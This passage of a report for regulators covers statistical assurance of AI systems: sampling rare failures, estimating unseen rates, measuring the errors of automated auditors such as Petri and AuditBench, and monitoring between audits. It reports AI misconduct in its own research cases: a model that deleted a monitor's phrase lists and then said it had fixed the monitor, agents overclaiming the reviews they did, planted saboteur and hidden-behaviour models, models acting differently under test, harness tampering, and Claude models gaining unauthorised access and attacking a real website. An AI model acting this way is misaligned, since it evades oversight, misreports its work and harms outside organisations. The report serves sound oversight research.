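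Generating more prompts from the same templates barely helps. At this correlation, prompts from 100 templates can never provide more information than 500 independent prompts, even if the software generates a million of them. Writing more templates helps a great deal, since 10,000 prompts from 1,000 templates provide as much information as about 3,570 independent prompts. A regulator who pays for or approves a test should therefore care more about the number of templates than the number of prompts.

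The correlation between failures is hard to estimate. If the model never fails in testing, the results do not vary, so the assurer cannot calculate which prompts tend to fail together. She has to use an estimate from tests of an earlier or weaker model, and she should tell the regulator where it came from.

There is good evidence that failures cluster. Kim and colleagues made about 100,000 versions of each arithmetic problem by changing its names and numbers. On one problem about juggling balls, gpt-oss-20b made 82 percent of its errors when a particular fraction was 2/7. A test set that happened to leave out that value would have missed most of the errors. The clustering was strongest when the researchers took the majority answer from many attempts, which removes random slips and leaves consistent mistakes.

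The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a question is worded. Angell and colleagues had another AI model rewrite harmful questions in 25 ways without trying to trick the model under test. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering the original wording harmfully. For the riskiest rewording, the chance was 19 percent. An assurer who tried only the original wording 10,000 times would have learned almost nothing about how the model responds to other wordings.

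### Drawing the sample from real use

Varied prompts can still differ from what people really ask. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes how the company tests a new model before release using recent conversations with an older model. The company removes the older model's reply from each conversation and has the new model write one in its place. Researchers count the bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave. After the release, they can check the forecast by making the same measurement on live conversations.

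OpenAI tested this method on four releases in the GPT-5 series and registered its forecasts for one of them, GPT-5.4, in advance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method generally did better than traditional evaluations. The method also avoids most of the cues that let a model notice it is being tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulation correctly predicted whether errors would become more or less common 92 percent of the time. This result is encouraging, but the test is not demanding, because a forecast can get the direction right and still be wrong about the rate by a factor of ten.

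The method is harder to use for agents, because somebody has to simulate the websites, files and programs the agent would have worked with. It also doesn't reduce the number of samples needed, so OpenAI would still have to regenerate about 3 million conversations to have a good chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million.

For an assurer, the main obstacle is access. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see private conversations, and has tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as a substitute. The assurer could also pick conversations at random from the developer's full list and have the developer run her test on them inside its own systems. She would need to see only the totals and a few examples with personal details removed. She should make the selection herself, because a developer could easily leave out the conversations most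 likely to go wrong.

### Looking where failures are likely

Random sampling uses most tests on harmless uses of the system. If the assurer has some idea where the failures are, she can find one with far fewer tests.

Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 uses, and 1 percent of uses, perhaps those that involve infectious diseases, account for 90 percent of the failures. The failure rate within that 1 percent is 0.9 × 0.00001 / 0.01, or 0.0009, which is about 1 in 1,100. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, an auditor needs about 3,330 tests from this group, compared with about 300,000 from all uses.

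To estimate the failure rate for the whole system, the auditor has to weight the targeted group's rate by its share of use. If she finds 9 failures in 10,000 targeted tests, the group's rate is 0.0009. The group makes up 1 percent of use, so it adds 0.000009, or 9 in a million, to the overall rate. She then has to add the contribution of the other 99 percent of uses, which she can learn only by sampling them too.

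Most of the advantage of targeting disappears if the target is wrong. If the chosen 1 percent holds only 10 percent of the failures, her 3,330 tests have about a 28 percent chance of finding at least one. If failures are no more common there than elsewhere, the chance is about 3 percent. In either case she would probably find no failures and might be reassured by that.

Even if she targets the right uses, that does not help her show that the remaining uses are safe. If she also runs 10,000 tests on the other 99 percent and finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on their failure rate, which is 30 times the overall failure rate in this example. Targeting reduces the number of tests needed to find failures, but not the number needed to show that failures are rare. It suits a regulator who is looking for violations, but a regulator who must approve a claim about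 a whole system also needs a large random sample.

Software can also learn which problems are likely to cause failures. Kim and colleagues started with evenly spread problems, noted which numbers and names appeared in the failures, and sampled those more heavily in the next round. After ten rounds, they estimated the overall failure rate by giving less weight to results from the kinds of problem they had oversampled. They kept between 10 and 50 percent of the sampling evenly spread so that a wrong guess could not exclude any part of the problem set.

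In the best case, the procedure needed 156 times fewer tests than sampling evenly to get an equally precise answer. Most savings were far smaller, and in a few cases there were none because the failures were too spread out. The procedure also needs some failures to learn from, so it keeps sampling evenly if the first rounds find none.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

Some failures are so rare that an assurer is unlikely to see one even with a good target. Since 2024, researchers have been developing ways to use more common events to estimate how often such failures occur.

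Wu and Hilton (2024) posed a simple version of this problem for language models. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would make one chosen token, a word or part of a word, the model's top choice for what comes next. In one approach, they searched for inputs that made the token more likely and then reweighted the results. In another, they fitted a curve to the model's internal scores and extended it to values they had not observed. Predicting one token is much simpler than predicting a harmful plan, and later researchers moved on to whole replies.

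#### Extending the trend from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a prompt that has never produced a harmful reply still has some chance of producing one. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, had a model write large numbers of requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured each request's chance of getting a harmful answer. They took the ten requests with the highest chances in a small test set and fitted a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, to how the highest chance grows with the number of requests. They then extended the line to predict the highest chance in a much larger set.

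Forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000 requests were made from sets of 100 to 1,000 and checked against the larger sets. The forecast chance of failure was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fifty-fold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

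To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which leaves out the many other ways it could word the same information. In a smaller check using complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The method assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the requests the model will receive in use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may break this assumption by adapting to the model. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows mathematically that the forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer error, but that they can be too low when the test set happens to miss a rare type of prompt that is very likely to cause failure. If such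 prompts make up 1 in 5,000 requests, a test set of 1,000 has an 82 percent chance of containing none, while 100,000 real requests would contain about 20. The line then follows the wrong trend, and the assurer could not tell this from the test data.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their failures become easier to forecast, which reduced forecasting errors in two small experiments. The plain version of this training often made a model more predictable by making it riskier, so they blocked changes that would raise a prompt's risk. A regulator should be wary if a developer trains a model this way on the assurer's own test prompts, because the forecast might then be accurate only for those prompts.

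#### Sampling from a less safe version

An assurer can also deliberately make the model misbehave more often. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity while it writes, which makes harmful replies more common, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a failure. On five small models, they matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

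The correction works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. If it seldom writes the replies that make up most of the original's failures, a problem Yang and colleagues call under-coverage, the estimate can be far too low, or far too high when one of those replies happens to turn up. Their method adjusts the model's weights to make the event more common and limits how far the altered model drifts from the original. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with the training included.

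Those results are for events whose true rates Yang and colleagues could work out independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. The larger of their two models had about 2.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95 percent of estimates for the rarest events fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. That would be accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but not to decide whether a developer has met a precise limit.

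Developers often already have a less safe version of a model, because they can save a copy before or during its safety training. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the two versions in different proportions. They measure the failure rate for blends that fail often, then extend the trend to estimate the rate for the safe model. Reichherzer and colleagues build on this idea by exaggerating the difference between the two versions, going past the less safe one until failures are common enough to count. From the failures in a single batch of 1,024 replies, they calculate both the failure rate and how quickly it falls as the model moves back towards the safe version.

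The running example is a model trained to compare secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. The model typically makes no mistakes in 2,000 direct tests, but one batch from an exaggerated version of the model contained 124 failures. Of 41 failure rates estimated across this and other coding tasks, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. For the rarest failures, direct counting took hundreds of thousands of tests. All of this work used one model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code.

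Reichherzer and colleagues also tried reweighting, and their results show that under-coverage can badly mislead an assurer. On one task, the altered model wrote none of the faulty programs that the real model had written in direct tests. Two reweighted estimates were 1.3 and 1.6 percent of the true rate, and their narrow statistical margins fell far short of the true rate. An assurer would have confidently reported a rate 60 to 80 times too low. Extending the trend gave an estimate only 31 percent too high on that task, but eight times too low on another. The researchers could diagnose the problem only because they had the direct counts, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

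#### Copying promising replies

Liu and colleagues use the original model instead of an altered one. They have it write many replies at once, pausing at intervals to sort the unfinished replies by how likely each seems to end in failure. They copy some of the replies that seem more likely to fail, drop some of the common, harmless ones, and let the model continue. Each reply has a weight, which they divide among any copies. At the end, they add up the weights of the replies that failed.

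The weights make the estimate right on average, however well or badly the replies are sorted. Poor sorting makes individual estimates vary more, and a single run may still find no failures. If regulators change their definition of a failure, an assurer can regrade the same replies and the new estimate will still be right on average.

#### How far to trust the estimates

Reweighting and blending need the model's weights or its full token probabilities, and Liu and colleagues use its internal activity to sort replies. An assurer who can only send queries to the finished product is mostly limited to counting failures. This is another reason for a law to give her deeper access, or to require the developer to run these methods under her supervision.

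Most of the evidence on these methods comes from small models writing short replies. No one has yet shown that the methods give reliable failure rates for an AI agent that works for a day and makes thousands of choices. Before relying on a method, a regulator could have the assurer test it on the model in question by estimating the rate of a fairly common failure without knowing the answer. The regulator would then compare the estimate with a direct count. A close match would not prove that the method works for much rarer failures, but a poor match would be a good reason to reject it.

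*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can cause a false alarm or waste auditors' time. For a serious danger, a regulator can reasonably treat a high estimate as grounds for an inspection, but should not accept a low estimate as a substitute for other evidence of safety.

### Reporting a result that a regulator can use

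The statement "We tested the model extensively and found no failures" is nearly useless to an official. The table uses an invented chatbot test to show what she needs instead.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The failure | A reply containing working code for breaking into a computer |
| The system | The named version, with its filters on, as customers used it in October |
| The uses covered | Conversations in English; no business customers |
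| How the assurer chose the cases | 30,000 conversations, two from each of 15,000 users, which she drew at random from the full list |
| Effective sample size | About 25,000, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between conversations with the same user |
| Runs | One; nobody discarded any results |
| Failures found | None |
| Upper limit | 1 in 8,300, with 95 percent confidence |
| What the limit means in use | Up to 12,000 failures a day at 100 million uses a day |

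The last row is the most likely to change an official's decision. It shows that the system could still be failing 12,000 times a day even after a test of 30,000 conversations, which sounds thorough. The assurer should also state her grader's sensitivity and false alarm rate.

If the assurer has used one of the methods for estimating unseen rates, she should report that estimate separately from the limit. In this example, she might add that she estimates a rate of 1 in 2 million by extending a trend from a less safe version. The official can then see that counting supports only the claim of 1 in 8,300, and that the much lower rate depends on the trend continuing. The assurer should state that assumption and report how accurate the method has been on failures whose rates were already known.

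Before the assurer starts work, the regulator should decide how many failures it can accept. If it can accept 100 a day from a system with 100 million daily uses, the assurer needs about 3 million independent clean tests to show that the system meets the limit. If the budget covers only 30,000 tests, both know in advance that even a perfect result won't show this. They can then spend the money on a targeted search for failures or on testing the safeguards.

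## Measuring the errors of automated auditors

A sample of 2,995 clean tests supports an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate only if the judge of those tests would have recognised a failure. In an automated audit, the judge is usually another AI model, which misses some failures and flags some acceptable behaviour. An assurer can measure both kinds of error by having experts review the same material or by planting known faults for the tool to find.

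### How an automated audit runs

Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Petri follows the usual procedure for automated audits. A person writes a short instruction, called a seed, such as "see whether the model weakens a safety monitor when asked to repair it". An auditor model builds a scenario from the seed. It plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript against a rubric, a written list of behaviours to look for, and people read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

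In one such test, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), the auditor model posed as an employee and asked for help with a monitoring service that kept crashing. The tested model deleted the lists of suspicious phrases that the service was supposed to search for, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

Errors can enter before any test begins. The current version of Petri comes with more than 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, but it is unlikely to find a fault that none of them covers. Ready-made tests can also be wrong. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes 12 defects in a set of 102 science tasks, and the set's creators confirmed all 12. Some tasks were impossible to solve, and some of the grading rejected correct solutions.

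The auditor model may then run the test badly. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), existing auditor models playing a malicious user either refuse or fail to get the target to do harmful work, so the target looks safer than it is. An agent that reviews files may not open them all. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) planted defects, such as a payment system that kept full card numbers, in sets of files, compared what each agent said about its review with what it had opened, and found that some agents claimed to have done more than they had.

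The judge model may misread a transcript, and the software may lose a correct judgement when it combines thousands of scores into a summary. The person who reviews the results can dismiss false alarms, but she mostly sees what the tool reports, so she has little chance of noticing what it missed.

### Comparing the tool with expert reviewers

The most direct way to learn what a judge model misses is to have people read everything it read. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) did this in *Catching One in Five*, using test conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality check marked none as failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In another batch, it caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found. Many of the missed defects involved several turns of a conversation. In one test, a customer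 mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway, so judging the agent's response required remembering what was in the cart.

The judge model had detected many of the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. But its rubric had only three headings, for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of its 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under brand voice. None of the notes affected the verdict, because the software failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. This was one company's badly connected system, and other systems may do much better. Still, an official who had tested only the judge model would have rated it highly, so officials should measure the sensitivity of the final verdict they receive.

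Reviewers make mistakes too. In a later batch, Zhang and colleagues added a second check to try to refute each finding. It confirmed 85 of the 147 suspected problems and rejected 22 as errors by the reviewer or the judge.

Experts have to label enough cases of both kinds to turn such a comparison into error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether comments from two reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The judge correctly matched 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87 percent) and wrongly matched 3 of 94 other pairs (a false alarm rate of 3.2 percent). With only 94 cases, the true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 1 to 9 percent, which would mean 10,000 to 90,000 false alarms over a million transcripts.

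Having experts review a random sample of transcripts is a poor way to measure how many rare failures a tool misses. Suppose a million transcripts contain 100 failures, and the tool catches 80. If experts read a random 3,000 of the transcripts the tool passed, they would have about a 6 percent chance of seeing at least one of the other 20. They would probably find nothing even if the tool had missed all 100. To measure how well a tool catches rare failures, someone has to plant known failures in the transcripts.

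### Experiments with planted faults

Anthropic published early results of this kind in July 2025. One of its agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. According to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, another found the root cause of a model's misbehaviour in 10 to 13 percent of attempts, or 42 percent when researchers pooled the findings of several investigations.

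Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) then built a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to teach each behaviour, example conversations and documents describing it, and two methods to train the models not to confess. This gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour.

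| What the investigator had besides ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote many fragments of text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that had the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplied the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Results from the first version of Petri | 30.9% |
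| A change to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The improvement depended on the helper model. When the investigator wrote its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with conversation alone, partly because it seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the investigator never tried it. Petri's results may have hurt the investigator's performance because Petri's standard seeds concentrate on sabotage. The investigator followed those leads and asked fewer questions of its own. A tool can therefore produce good evidence in a demonstration without improving an audit.

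Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest, where no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* later tested a method that looks for differences between a model and a reference version. The method did much better on models that had learned the fault from documents but stayed near the baseline on models that had learned it from conversations. Nobody knows which type is closer to a real fault in a frontier model, so an official should not rely on a success rate from only one type.

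AuditBench also gives no false alarm rate, because every model had a planted behaviour and a run could succeed despite nine wrong guesses. Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, added two clean versions without that training, and ran Petri on all five with Anthropic's usual settings. Petri's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its judge had correctly flagged individual transcripts from the other two, but they didn't stand out in the averages because even the clean versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five versions correctly within two hours. Three saboteurs are too few to give a rate, and nobody had trained them to hide.

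The highest success rate comes from audits of simpler models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 copies with flaws, such as underestimating the risk for a group of patients or treating a dangerous symptom as a good sign. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, audited each of them three times without knowing which had flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed copies (96 percent). The three runs on a model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 successes out of 24, and the true rate could be as low as 80 percent. The prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a kind it didn't name might be harder to find.

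The false alarm rate in this experiment depends on what counts as an alarm. In 21 of 24 runs on clean models, the auditor reported at least one problem. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60 percent failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but 15 percent of all checkable reports described something they could not find in the model. When a model had a planted flaw, the auditor nearly always listed it first. A regulator could reasonably have a program check each report against the model before anyone reads it.

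An auditing tool can always catch more problems by flagging more. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) trained a small model to find tampering in the changes that AI agents make to the software around them. Training raised the share of planted tampering that the model located from 48.2 to 83.4 percent, but the model also flagged 81.2 percent of planted harmless changes. The paper recommends the model for screening. At those rates, however, it would send most harmless changes to inspectors, and a flag would barely raise the likelihood that a change was tampering.

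The models assumed to be free of the behaviour being tested need checking as well. Anthropic tested Bloom, a tool that measures one chosen behaviour at a time, on ten models instructed to act oddly, and it distinguished nine of them from a normal Claude model. A manual review of the tenth case showed that the normal model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. Without the review, Bloom's failure to distinguish the two would have looked like an error, although it was correct.

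### What the error rates do to an audit

Suppose an assurer has a tool with 80 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false alarm rate, which would be good by the standard of these experiments. She runs it on a million transcripts, 100 of which are real failures. It flags 80 of the failures, along with 1 percent of the 999,900 acceptable transcripts, or 9,999. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the roughly 10,080 flagged transcripts is a real failure. Reading them all at five minutes each would take a person 840 hours and would not uncover the 20 failures the tool missed.

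Perfect sensitivity would catch only 20 more real failures. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would reduce the false alarms to about 100, and nearly half of the flags would then be real. When failures are this rare, lowering the false alarm rate saves reviewers far more work than improving sensitivity does, although only better sensitivity will find the 20 missed failures.

An assurer who wants only the number of failures might try to correct the count instead of reading the flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction that dates from 1978. Applied to failures, it is

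true failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.010079 − 0.01) / (0.8 − 0.01), or 0.0001, which is the correct 100 in a million. But the answer is correct only because the example supplies exact error rates. If the assurer had measured the false alarm rate as 0.9 percent, the formula would give about 1,360 failures, and at 1.1 percent the result would be negative. To know the rate even to within a tenth of a percentage point, she would need experts to label about 38,000 acceptable transcripts.

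*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is also unstable for a weak judge, one whose sensitivity is not far above its false alarm rate. The correction cannot recover the true rate if a tool flags nothing, as in the coffee company's batch of 100. It is useful for common failures, but when failures are rare, somebody has to read the flags.

An assurer also needs more clean tests if her tool misses some failures. If a model fails once in 1,000 uses and the tool detects 80 percent of failures, the chance of detecting a failure in any one test is 0.0008. For a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one failure, she needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0008), or 3,744 tests, compared with 2,995 if the tool detected every failure. If it detects 20 percent, she needs nearly 15,000.

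At a 1 percent false alarm rate, those 3,744 tests would produce about 37 flags even if the model were perfect. Someone would have to read all of the flags and correctly dismiss them before the sample could be called clean.

### When two auditors miss the same failure

Adding a second tool seems an obvious way to catch what the first one missed. If two tools each miss 20 percent of failures and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4 percent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for errors that overlap. If the tools miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the failures, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

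m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models judging true and false claims. Using one method of reading the models' internal activity, they found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Two tools that each miss 20 percent of problems would both miss about 10 percent at the first correlation and about 8 percent at the second, so choosing tools from different families would help a little. With a second method, however, pairs from different families accepted slightly more of the same false claims than pairs from the same family.

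Other experiments also suggest that AI judges from different companies are less independent than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families gave about as much information as two independent judges.

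If an assurer uses the audited developer's own model as a judge, it may well pass risky answers that the developer's training treats as acceptable. Kim, Garg and colleagues found cases in which judges considerably overstated the accuracy of models from their own provider. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the bias. But *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern of this kind when AI judges graded answers for child safety. The bias seems to vary with the task, so an assurer should measure it for her own task rather than rely on hiding the developer's name.

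If every assurer uses the same tool, one blind spot can affect the whole industry. Five assurers might audit five developers with a tool that cannot recognise one kind of sabotage. All five developers would pass, and the agreement would look like good evidence. A regulator that re-inspected them with the same tool would repeat the mistake. A shared open tool has advantages, since anyone can examine it and officials can compare results between developers. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI developer. That removes a conflict of interest, but two audits that use Petri are still not independent of each other.

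Assurers can reduce shared misses by changing how they combine judges' verdicts. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* compared a majority vote among 14 judges with a rule that rejected an output if any four objected. The four-objection rule cut the worst error from 14.8 to 2.8 percent. A similar rule for safety failures would probably raise more false alarms, which may be acceptable if the failure is serious. It still cannot catch a failure that all 14 judges accept. Catching that failure requires a different kind of check, such as running the code that a model wrote or comparing its claims with a trusted source. *JuryProbe* (2026) similarly checks a panel's riskier approvals against outside evidence.

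### What a pass means

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A pass is therefore evidence about behaviour under test conditions, and more tests of the same kind do not make it better evidence about ordinary use. If an assurer finds no failures in a sample and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate, that limit also applies only to test conditions. A tool's sensitivity has the same limitation if it was measured on planted faults that appear whether or not the model is being observed. A failure during a test is still worth investigating, because it shows that the model can behave that way.

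Assurers can at least make tests harder for models to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored Petri's transcripts by how hard they were to distinguish from real use. In tests for cheating on coding tasks, the average score rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent when they gave the auditor model real instructions, tool descriptions and code. The tested models cheated about as often as before, which is mildly reassuring for that behaviour.

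### What to require before accepting a verdict

Before accepting a tool's passing result in place of any inspection, the regulator should have someone other than the vendor test the tool on faults the vendor has not seen. The faults should resemble the violations the law is meant to prevent, and the testers should plant them in more than one way and include cases with no faults. If the tool finds all 14 of 14 independent faults, the regulator can say with 95 percent confidence that its sensitivity to such faults is above 80 percent. To show sensitivity above 90 percent, the tool must find all of 29 faults, and to show sensitivity above 95 percent, all of 59. Repeated runs on the same fault count as one test.

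The test should cover the whole procedure, including the human review, and the regulator should score the final report. During a real audit, the regulator can also add a few transcripts containing known failures to the ordinary ones, without telling the reviewers, and check whether those failures appear in the report.

Assurers should hand over the record of every test the auditor model planned, ran, refused or abandoned, so that nobody has to rely on the model's own account of its work. A test the auditor model refused to run should count as missing. For any failure that could cause serious harm, at least one check should use neither the audited developer's model nor the tool that other assurers use. A person or a simple script may be enough for that check.

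A vendor that changes the auditor model, the judge or the rubric has in effect produced a new tool, so somebody should measure its errors again. The regulator should also require new measurements when an assurer uses the tool on a different kind of system, since success with stroke models is little evidence of how well the tool would handle an agent that writes code. If nobody has measured a tool's sensitivity to a particular failure, a pass should not count as evidence that the system is free of that failure.

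## Monitoring a system between audits

Monitoring has to cover the time between audits, because even an accurate audit describes a system as it was when the assurer tested it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". Yet New York City lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year, and an EU certificate for a biometric system can last four years.

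### Why a certificate ages

The most obvious way a system changes between audits is that it gets a new model. An assurer who audited Anthropic's products in the summer of 2026 would probably not have covered Claude Sonnet 5.5, for which Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) has a report dated October 2. New tools can matter as much as new models. If a company lets its customer-service chatbot issue refunds, a mistake that used to produce only a wrong answer can now lead to a wrong payment.

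A system's users can also change between audits. An assurer may test a homework helper on university students' questions, and it may later become popular with 12-year-olds. Her upper limit on its failure rate would not cover the children's conversations, even though the software is the same, because it applies only to the kind of conversation she sampled.

Safeguards can also change by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model uploaded a malicious software package and another attacked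 a real company's website in four runs. If an audit had relied on the tests being cut off from the internet, its conclusion would no longer have been valid, even though nobody had decided to change the setup.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Assurers would examine a company's governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, review the system again after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor its settings and behaviour continuously.

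### How long a fault goes unnoticed

If a fault begins at a random time in the year, the next annual audit is six months away on average, and the fault goes undetected for longer if that audit misses it. Suppose the fault makes a model fail once in 10,000 uses, and the assurer runs 2,995 tests with a tool that detects 80 percent of failures. Each audit then has a 21 percent chance of catching the fault, and the average time until one does is more than four years.

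Suppose that the same tool checks 1,000 randomly chosen interactions every day. It will detect an average of 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.8, or 0.08, failures a day. Its chance of detecting at least one on any day is about 7.7 percent, so the average wait is 1 / 0.077, or about 13 days. The tool will detect half of such faults within nine days, but one in twenty will take more than 37 days. If people use the system a million times a day, the fault will cause about 1,300 failures in 13 days, compared with about 18,000 in six months.

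Daily checking does better partly because it involves far more tests, 365,000 a year. An assurer who ran all 365,000 in one annual audit would almost certainly find the fault too, but six months late on average.

Daily sampling takes much longer to detect rarer failures. If the model fails once in a million uses, an assurer who checks 1,000 interactions a day will take nearly three and a half years on average to detect a failure. To get back to 13 days, she would need to check 100,000 interactions a day or concentrate on the uses where she expects failures.

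### What to check and whom to alert

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent that answers customers' questions and moves money between their accounts. For every action, the bank logs the time, the model version, the settings, the tool the agent used and whether a filter intervened. The bank keeps the log in tamper-evident form, where the agent can't access it. The table shows one way to monitor such a system.

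| What to check | How often | What raises an alarm | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and filters, against the audited ones | Constantly | Any difference | The assurer suspends the findings that it affects and tests again |
| The agent's tools and permissions | Constantly | A new tool or a higher transfer limit | An audit of the new power before customers can use it |
| Whether the filters block known harmful requests | Every hour | One request gets through | The bank repairs the filter, and the assurer looks for harm in the meantime |
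| 1,000 random conversations, plus all transfers above a set size | Every day | A confirmed serious failure, or an unusual number of flags | A fresh audit if nobody can find the cause or the repair fails |
| The number of logged transfers, against the bank's payment records | Every day | Missing entries | An inspection if the bank cannot explain them |

Alarms should reach the bank's engineers and the assurer at the same time. The engineers can stop the harm fastest, and the assurer can see whether they do. A regulator could not read every alarm, but the software should alert it automatically if an alarm involves serious harm or stays open for more than, say, three days. The assurer's own deadline for reporting should run from the time of the alarm, which the software records. Under the July FRONTIER Act, it runs from when she changes her mind.

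A new audit is the right response when a company has openly changed its system or cannot explain a fault in it. Missing logs, an unreported change or repeatedly ignored alarms suggest that somebody is hiding something, and the regulator should then send inspectors.

### Repeating a test every day

The 13-day average assumes that somebody reads each flag the day it appears. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, 1,000 checks a day produce about 10 flags on a healthy system, which one person can read in an hour. But 100,000 checks a day produce about 1,000 flags, and an assurer may be tempted to wait until the daily count looks unusual before reading any. An assurer cannot detect a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses from the count alone, because at 1,000 checks a day such a failure raises the average only from 10 flags to 10.08.

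Flag counts can reveal more common faults. Suppose a filter breaks and the system begins to fail once in 200 uses, raising the average from 10 flags a day to about 14. The assurer has to decide how many flags should set off the alarm.

| Alarm rule | False alarms on a healthy system | Average wait to detect the broken filter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or more flags in a day | About 17 a year | 3 days |
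| 21 or more flags in a day | About 1 every two years | 22 days |
| 16 or more in a day, then 120 or more in a fresh sample of 10,000 | About 1 every two years | 3 days |

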